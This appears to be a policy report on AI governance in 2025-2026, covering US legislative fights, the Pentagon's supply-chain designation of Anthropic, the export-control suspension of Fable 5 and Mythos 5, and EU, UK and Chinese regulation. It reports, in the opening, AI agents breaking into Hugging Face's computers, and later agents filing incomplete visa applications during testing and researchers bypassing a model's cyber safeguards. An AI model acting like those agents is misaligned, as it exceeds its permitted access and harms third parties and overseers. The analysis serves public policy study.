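In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face. One legislative response was a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) lists it among the developments of early September. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that AI companies were building systems they would be unable to control.

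Dozens of members of Congress then promoted proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for switches that could shut down dangerous systems and for a federal AI agency modelled on those for nuclear energy and aviation, which license what they regulate. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill that would require developers to test models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers. Senator Bernie Sanders and other progressives wanted to ban superintelligence.

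Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, said he hoped to make progress on Klobuchar's bill and called the situation "scary stuff". He also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated his warning with groups that campaign about AI risk. His shift fits the earlier illustration of a legislator who has become more afraid of the hazard. But a senator risks little by saying that a bill deserves progress, and Congress had few working days left before the elections.

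Trump continued to invoke rivalry with China, naming it in a post on 21 September as the main threat to an American victory in AI. He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He supported some restrictions, having earlier said that he favoured kill switches, but warned that burdensome rules could make the United States lose the race.

A scholar of international relations replied in The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) that slower American progress would also slow China. Chinese companies use *distillation*, training new models on the outputs of stronger ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares China to a water skier behind an American speedboat, partly because China has only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States.

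The analogy supports a weaker conclusion than the scholar draws. If American companies slowed, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models and close some of the gap before they ran out of better models to copy. China's AI would advance more slowly than it otherwise would have, which matters if the technology itself is the danger, but a president who cares most about the size of America's lead would still object.

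### The elections and the next defence bill

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress (Associated Press, *Democrats win House, take control of Congress*, 2026). From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They may have been worried about electricity bills or jobs, so the poll does not show that they were voting for safety rules.

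Later that month Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach known as *floor preemption*. Companies could still face different rules in different states, which the industry had been trying to avoid. She also wanted to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

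The outgoing Congress was still negotiating the 2027 defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) explain in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls total defence spending the hardest point of contention, followed by how to respond to possible new military action against Iran.

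House leaders of both parties wanted the final bill to restrict chip sales. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese customers from using them remotely. A scandal over Nvidia's links to a customer suspected of supplying China had added to the pressure, as had records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Congress had not settled the text as of the start of December.

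If the ban passes, it will write a security control into statute and take some discretion away from the president. The rivalry with China would also have led Congress to pass a law to slow Chinese AI before passing one to free American developers from state rules.

### Why there is no federal statute

Two kinds of federal law are missing, and the possible explanations imply different things about them. The table shows what each explanation would imply if it were the only cause.

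| Explanation | A law that overrides state AI rules | A law that sets federal safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry framing | Passes | Fails |
| Industry lobbying | Passes | Fails or is weak |
| Federalism | Fails | Can pass if states keep their powers |
| Gridlock | Fails | Fails |

Neither law has passed, so only gridlock can explain both columns by itself. It also explains failures unrelated to China. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* recounts that in 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act, and that the bill then died in the House. Congress could not pass a popular bill to protect children, so it might have failed to regulate frontier AI even if China had no AI companies.

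Gridlock is a less convincing explanation for the moratorium's defeat. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1 and passed the rest of the bill the same day.

Federalism explains that vote better, but some of the opposition was conditional. Blackburn objected to removing state protections before Congress had replaced them, and in 2026 she promoted a package that combined preemption with federal rules for children. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia is also willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Politicians who oppose preemption on principle would reject it even alongside strong federal rules, so those who changed their minds when such rules were on offer were objecting to the lack of a replacement.

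The industry tried to influence the result. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to state AI rules, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Companies also have a reason unrelated to China to want preemption, because complying with one set of rules is cheaper than complying with fifty. But the industry lost both attempts at preemption in 2025, and its members disagree. Anthropic often supports stricter rules than its competitors do, and industry groups sometimes cancelled out each other's election spending.

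Chip exports help separate the effects of lobbying and rivalry framing, which usually push policy in the same direction. A politician who fears China and one who listens to AI companies may vote alike on state laws. The two motives conflict on chip exports, because fear of China is a reason to ban sales that Nvidia wants to make. In December 2025 Nvidia got most of what it wanted, when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act and the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A ban in the 2027 defence bill would be evidence that fear of China can also prevail against the industry. The comparison is imperfect because the industry is divided on chip exports too, and AI developers such as Anthropic want strict controls.

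The argument about the race with China appears many times in the public record of 2025 and 2026, but the record does not clearly show that it changed anyone's mind. Private vote counts and later interviews might reveal legislators who dropped their support for a safety rule after hearing the argument. Polls suggest that it has not turned most voters against strict rules.

The next Congress may provide a better test. If Democratic leaders bring a safety bill to a vote and it fails because committees cannot agree on who controls it, gridlock will be the likelier explanation. Some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority. If all 56 Democratic senators support a bill, they will still need four Republicans to end debate. Trump could then veto the bill, citing China. An override requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives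 and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Those Republicans would have to choose between the bill and the president's argument about China. No member of Congress has yet had to make that choice in a vote on federal safety rules for frontier AI.

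## Security powers used on AI companies in 2025 and 2026

While Congress argued over federal AI rules, the executive branch used its existing powers on AI companies. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and in June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use the company's newest models. Trump also created two voluntary arrangements, one for testing models before release and the other for safety practices inside AI companies.

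### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September it insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military should make operational decisions but argued that current AI systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

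On 4 March 2026, around the start of a war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices, under different procurement laws, designating it a supply-chain risk. The government had mostly used this label for foreign adversaries. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the notices in different courts and got opposite results, much as Bernstein and Junger did in their encryption cases.

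In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. The judge found that it was invalid under section 3252 of title 10 and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that someone will sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise manipulate" a product.

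Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implied malice, which Hegseth had not alleged. The majority read the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the company's motives did not matter. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Nearly every software supplier can send updates, so the ruling could apply to many other domestic companies.

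Pentagon officials feared that Claude might stop working during an operation after an Anthropic executive raised concerns about its use in an overseas mission, according to the opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. That fear is a good reason for the military to find another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in their own Pentagon work.

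The court was also lenient about procedure. It cited the urgency of the war and held that any failure to consult Anthropic beforehand was harmless, because consultation would not have changed Hegseth's decision. By that reasoning, an official who has already decided has less need to hear the other side. The government also kept using Claude, which makes the urgency harder to believe.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the San Francisco injunction covers only the section 3252 designation, so the FASCSA restrictions still bind contractors, although some reports suggested that the injunction had lifted the ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still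 pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A voluntary preview with a classified threshold

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a promise not to stifle AI companies and a warning that advanced AI raises new national-security considerations. It names no statute as its authority, whereas Biden's 2023 AI order relied partly on the Defense Production Act.

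The order directed several departments to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to select those partners.

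In 1987, Congress put NIST rather than the NSA in charge of securing civilian government computers. Under the 2026 order, the NSA makes the main decision about frontier models, and the departments that set up the process consult the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. This shifts authority towards an intelligence agency, although no civilian regulator previously had the power to approve models.

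The order bars the use of its provisions to create mandatory licensing, and the government had to negotiate even the length of the voluntary preview. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. Leicht says in *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, that the administration then refused to publish the framework. The public can therefore read the order, which has no expiry date, but cannot see what puts a model over the threshold or how the previews are supposed to work.

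### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding.

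On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model, whether that person lived abroad, lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg reported its contents.

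The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the Commerce Department require licences when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

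Both grounds were open to challenge:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill to let it regulate remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that it lacked the power.
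- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

The June letter was more clearly an exceptional measure than the October 2022 chip controls, which used the department's established authority over exports of goods. In the letter, the department stretched the same 2018 statute to cover a service. The letter named a single company and took effect immediately. The department also claimed a power over remote access that Congress was still considering whether to grant.

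The letter's licence requirement also fitted the danger poorly, because it applied only to foreigners and an American criminal could have exploited the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. Officials had export law available, so they addressed a worry about misuse with a restriction based on nationality. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Three days later Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

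Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic maintained that the original bypass had revealed nothing unusual. In one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

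If that is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have feared that a small bypass would lead to a more serious one. Because officials never published their evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the suspension was reasonable.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump took a lighter approach in the autumn. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised to monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also promised internal checks, audits and third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive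 Orders* (2026).

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its three vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had publicly called Amodei a liar during the dispute over Claude. Hegseth is also a member, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

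The Force can recommend measures but has no power of its own to license or stop a model. Its reported charter covers whether companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, as well as the consequences of too much regulation. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study risks to infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of AI models, as RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports. The Force has 120 days from its creation, until about 1 February 2027, to advise the president.

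Clayton already uses his position informally. During testing, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. Clayton said the government had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he says the government must be informed at each step but should not hold developers back. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

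### Restraint and punishment

| | Pentagon designation | June order | Commerce directive | Autumn arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides?** | The defense secretary, with review by courts | The president; the NSA director decides which models are covered | The commerce secretary | The president and six companies; the intelligence director chairs the Force |
| **By what procedure?** | Notices under procurement law, then lawsuits | An executive order, then a voluntary framework | A letter with immediate effect, then private talks | A voluntary pledge and an advisory group |
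| **How much is public?** | A good deal, because of the lawsuits | The order, but not the threshold or the framework | The government published neither the letter nor its evidence | The accord's main terms; the charter through press reports |
| **Slower or faster?** | Pushes companies towards fewer limits on military use; effect on development unclear | May delay release by up to 30 days | Suspended access for 18 days | No compulsory delay |

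The executive branch made the initial decision in every case, but it did not take AI regulation away from a functioning civilian regulator, because no federal agency had statutory power to approve frontier models. In June, Lutnick's letter was the only federal measure that took a frontier model off the market. The letter was a stronger restriction than anything in California's SB 53, and it came from officials who normally opposed AI regulation.

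The two actions against Anthropic had opposite aims. The Commerce Department restrained the company because it thought Fable 5 was too easy to misuse, while the Pentagon punished it for trying to restrain the military. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms rather than civilian regulation, but Congress had not set equivalent limits for it to rely on. Other developers now know that they could lose business with every defence contractor if they insist on similar terms.

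The designation's effect on the pace of AI is hard to estimate. It could reduce Anthropic's income and make the Pentagon's contractors switch to other models, which might slow some military projects. It could also lead competitors to accept military uses they would otherwise refuse. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). People who want the United States to lead in AI evidently disagree about whether a developer should be able to limit military use of its models.

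### How much delay the measures caused

A rough calculation puts the 18-day suspension in proportion. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling about every four months, or 120 days. Eighteen days is 15% of that. If all AI development stopped for d days, the length of task that AI could complete would afterwards be

2<sup>−d/120</sup>

times what it would otherwise have been. The table applies this to the suspension and to the preview periods that officials and companies discussed for the June order.

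| Delay | Days | Share of a doubling | Reduction in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview that some in industry wanted | 14 | 12% | 8% |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 18 | 15% | 10% |
| Longest preview in the signed order | 30 | 25% | 16% |
| Longest preview in the May draft | 90 | 75% | 41% |

These figures are close to upper limits, because the measures affected access and not training. A complete 18-day halt would have left AI able to complete nine-hour tasks when it would otherwise have managed ten-hour ones. The directive covered only two Anthropic models. Customers could still use the company's older models, and its competitors could keep working.

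Anthropic probably continued training models during the suspension. The letter required licences for access but did not order the company to stop developing models, and Anthropic trained its new safety classifier in that period. However, the company did not say in its two statements whether it kept training frontier models. Its foreign employees initially lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted them only for Mythos 5. If researchers relied on these models in their work, the directive may have slowed development a little.

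The indirect effects could last longer. On 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Leicht identifies the company as OpenAI and the models as its GPT-5.6 series. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and computing power for testing. If developers now wait for officials before every major release, the total delay could exceed 18 days. However, a developer that runs its own safety tests during the government's preview may lose no time.

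None of the four measures made a company stop training a model. Only the accord directly addresses training, which it calls on companies to monitor. A developer could comply with all four and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

### Selective controls on chips and weights

The government's export policy was not consistently strict, which suggests that security was not its overriding concern. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule on chips and model weights and would not enforce it, according to Mayer Brown. In June 2026 the department restricted access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals.

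The diffusion rule would not have prevented the June emergency, because it covered model weights, which Anthropic's customers did not receive when they used Fable 5. But companies could plan for the rule because it had published criteria and a request for comments, while the June letter gave Anthropic no time to plan.

By May 2026 the department had approved large sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In June, a Canadian employee of an Anthropic customer could not use Fable 5, while Chinese companies had approval to buy chips they could use to train and run their own models.

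Officials could argue that the cases differ because a hacker could have misused Fable 5 that same weekend, whereas a chip takes months to contribute to a new model. Chip sales also bring American companies revenue. Still, an administration that considered China's progress a threat to national survival would have struggled to justify the sales. The administration's choices suggest that officials invoke security when a particular incident alarms them, and can put commercial interests first when none does.

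### Proposals for the next dispute

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published one of the main critiques of the June measures, Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves attention from security officials, but objects that a small group now decides who may use the best models, on criteria that outsiders cannot see. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office has published statutory powers to evaluate models.

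Hurel expects three kinds of harm:

- **Fragmentation:** companies and governments each set their own levels of access, and outside evaluators cannot tell whether theirs is sufficient.
- **Exclusion:** foreign users who can lose a model overnight look for alternatives, including freely available Chinese models.
- **Capture:** each company negotiates alone with the government, so a company that has just been declared a supply-chain risk is in no position to refuse a "voluntary" preview.

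The evidence is strongest for capture. Less than three weeks after the directive, Anthropic offered the government earlier access, computing power and staff. It had worked with officials for nearly two years and may have wanted to offer much of this anyway, but it was negotiating while its best models were offline. The evidence for exclusion is weaker. Hurel cites new British and European plans for home-grown AI, but governments also have industrial reasons for such plans, so the suspension may have had little influence on them.

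Hurel proposes a shared, public standard for access that would define terms such as "trusted partner" and state what triggers a review. She also asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or just the period companies would accept. The reduction from 90 days suggests that bargaining played a part. Governments could keep some details classified, and the standard would still help companies resist improper pressure and give foreign governments a model to copy. Hurel acknowledges that standards bodies usually move more slowly than security officials, so she would start with minimum disclosure rules.

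Anton Leicht is less hopeful about returning the issue to ordinary politics. He thinks governments will not leave models that can attack infrastructure entirely in private hands, and he shares some of their worries. AI also needs huge data centres and heavy investment, so governments can control it more easily than they could encryption. He expects each incident to bring an excessive response that officials later soften but do not fully reverse. He thinks people who dislike this should focus on how the government divides its new power.

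He wants civilian agencies to keep a role alongside intelligence agencies, Congress to pass at least a modest law, and independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models. He also proposes protecting whistleblowers and creating a body to investigate AI incidents, modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If expertise exists outside government, officials will find it harder to claim that only people with security clearances can judge a model.

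The record supports parts of Leicht's argument. The government lifted the June controls, but Anthropic's new commitments remained, and an intelligence official now chairs the main policy group. Other events fit his argument less well. Trump's accord relied on companies to police themselves, which did little to extend state control. Leicht also describes developers as too frightened to test the government's threats, yet Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases. Outside evaluators could also become dependent on the government or the AI companies if no one else pays them.

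Martijn Rasser addresses a narrower problem, the lack of any step between ignoring a reported danger and shutting a model down. He proposes a statutory agency to review AI security, with purpose-built emergency powers, remedies proportionate to the danger, and safeguards against capture by industry. Allied governments could eventually recognize its findings. He answers critics who worry that companies would capture the agency by arguing that the June shutdown was already a form of capture, because one company's unverified claim about another led to a worldwide suspension.

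A graduated response to the Amazon report might have begun with independent tests, followed by a deadline for fixing the classifier. If that failed, officials could have required Anthropic to restrict cybersecurity requests, and suspended the model only as a last resort. Mayer Brown mentions that, under existing law, the Commerce Department could instead publish a control on any model above stated technical limits. Every developer would then know the rule in advance.

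Rasser's agency might slow some releases that currently face no compulsory review, but it might also prevent long shutdowns over minor flaws. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, so at least two of the companies that would face such reviews accept the idea in principle. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend an agency in February, but only Congress could create one with new legal powers.

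## The European Union, the United Kingdom and China compared

The European Union has a civilian body with the legal power to examine frontier models and, in urgent cases, keep them off the market. The United States would need Congress to create one. Britain has expert testers, but they lack that power. China's government openly treats AI as a matter of security, yet the country has binding rules and a regulator that enforces them. Its rules are not the weakest of the three, so security framing does not always weaken civilian rules. The EU has postponed some of its own rules for reasons that had little to do with security.

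### What the EU left out of the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor that builds targeting software for an army, as well as the army itself.

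The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Suppose an intelligence agency commissions a facial recognition system to catch spies and then lends it to the police for a robbery investigation. According to the Act's recitals, even a temporary loan brings the system under the Act. A general-purpose model used by both office workers and soldiers isn't exclusively military either, so its developer presumably keeps its ordinary duties.

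Negotiators settled the wording of the AI Act's national security exception late in the talks, according to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog. The essay's abstract, in IViR's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied when a government made telecoms companies hand over data for national security. The essay adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. An investigation into a planned bombing could fall under either.

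Because of the exclusion, the Act does not restrict some of the most dangerous uses of AI. But the exclusion gave defence ministries and intelligence agencies no new say over civilian AI.

### Security inside civilian rules

Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, doubts that security and regulation can be kept separate. Other scholars had noticed that European governments increasingly pursue security by regulating private companies, because the companies own the technology. Mügge argues that security concerns also shape regulation, and that there is now "more security in regulation". He uses "securitization" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does, to mean the degree to which people understand and govern something as relevant to security.

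In his explanation, officials don't know what AI will be able to do and can't easily judge the experts who tell them. When in doubt, they treat a technology as a security matter. Because AI has so many uses, this can lead them to treat much ordinary regulation as a security matter too. Companies can take advantage by selling governments unnecessary systems or promoting rules that benefit themselves.

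Security thinking also changes how regulators deal with other countries. A regulator concerned with trade can accept an agreement that benefits both sides, whereas one concerned with security asks which side gains more. Mügge saw this in American arguments that Europe should give up its separate approach to AI and join an alliance against China. He thought such an alliance would stifle Europe's own rules, though security fears could also make governments keener on international agreements to avoid an arms race.

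The clearest European example is facial recognition. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned most live facial recognition in public places but made exceptions for the police, and the final Act kept a version of them. Police can use it to look for kidnapping victims, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes. Security arguments weakened the ban, but legislators added a civilian check by normally requiring approval from a judge or an independent authority.

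Europe's alliance with the United States has not suppressed its AI rules so far. In 2022, Mügge called the outcome undecided. The EU later passed the AI Act. In June 2026, the United States cut European users off from Anthropic's newest models, which gave Europe little reason to leave AI policy to Washington.

Security concerns also strengthened some of the EU's rules. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in 2025, lists four dangers that developers of the most capable models should assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Most of these would interest a defence ministry, but a civilian office supervises the assessments. This is close to what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call risk-based securitization.

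### The Commission's powers over models

That civilian office is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself if the documents were not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for source code. Each request for access must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

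These powers took effect in August 2026, two weeks after *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out how the European Commission would use them. Evaluators can ask for a model's weights and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing. When choosing experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer over the previous 12 months.

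The same regulation gives the Commission an emergency power to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The Commission can use it if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding (an initial view of the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act.

Like the letter that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, this power lets officials act before they investigate fully. The regulation gives developers at least 21 days to answer findings that could lead to a fine, but the Commission can issue an emergency order before that stage. The main difference is that the Commission must point to a breach of a published law, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commerce Department relied on a disputed reading of export law and didn't publish its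 evidence.

Developers can also tell in advance whether the strictest duties are likely to apply to them. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The American preview scheme uses a classified threshold.

Legal powers don't guarantee that companies will cooperate. RUSI reports that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A testing body that cannot fine companies may therefore learn more from them than the AI Office does. It is also too early to know how often the Commission will use its new powers, or whether it would risk a trade dispute by blocking an American model.

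### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duties | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
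| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), presented the changes as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the burden of regulation. The Commission also gave the practical reason that technical standards were late and some member states had not yet chosen enforcement authorities, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), repeats the point about late standards near the start. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million, or less than one euro per person in the EU.

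The stated case for the delay was therefore about competitiveness and unfinished standards. The wider campaign for competitiveness does use some of the language of security. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the Commission, which helped start the campaign, called Europe's weak growth an "existential challenge". A legislator might see the delay as a way to keep up with America and China, which is a commercial form of rivalry framing. But even someone who did not think Europe was in danger could agree that companies should not have to meet standards that did not exist.

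The procedure was fast even without an emergency. The Commission called its amendments technical and did no formal impact assessment. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, finished the law in less than eight months, while the original Act took about three years. The approaching August deadline explains much of the hurry.

Legislators kept control throughout. As the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, the Commission wanted the new dates to depend partly on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council set fixed dates instead. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, points out that the law did not roll back anything already in force, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on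 AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a general pause. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

### Britain's institute and its missing bill

In November 2023, the British government set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, to be run with the Home Office, and closer links to defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

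Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This was partly true. The institute had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start, and it kept working on the risk that people might lose control of AI. It stayed in the same civilian department and still publishes many of its results. RUSI sees the new name as part of a wider shift from "safety" to "security" among organizations that examine AI, including the American testing body and some private evaluators. This shift may change what researchers study. If the institute stops looking at bias, civilian regulators will have less evidence for acting on it.

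But the renaming did not take away any legal power, because the institute never had any. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily before February 2025 and have done so since.

The more important check that Britain lacks is a law on frontier AI. In July 2024, the new Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. It later postponed the bill, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Existing laws, including those on data protection and online safety, still apply to AI, but none was written for frontier models.

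Unlike a US president, a British government with a large majority can pass most of the bills it wants, so the absence of a bill reflects a choice by ministers rather than gridlock. They had reasons besides security to wait, including a wish to attract AI investment, a difficult dispute over copyright, and reluctance to move away from the Trump administration's approach. In the same week as the renaming, Britain refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, partly on the ground that the text did not adequately address national security. The security argument may have helped ministers justify their general approach, but it is hard to find evidence that it stopped the bill.

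### Securitization in China

In China, by contrast, the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, according to Zeng (2021) in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*. The government draws on old anxieties about China's technological weakness, on the regime's concern for its own survival, and on tensions with other great powers.

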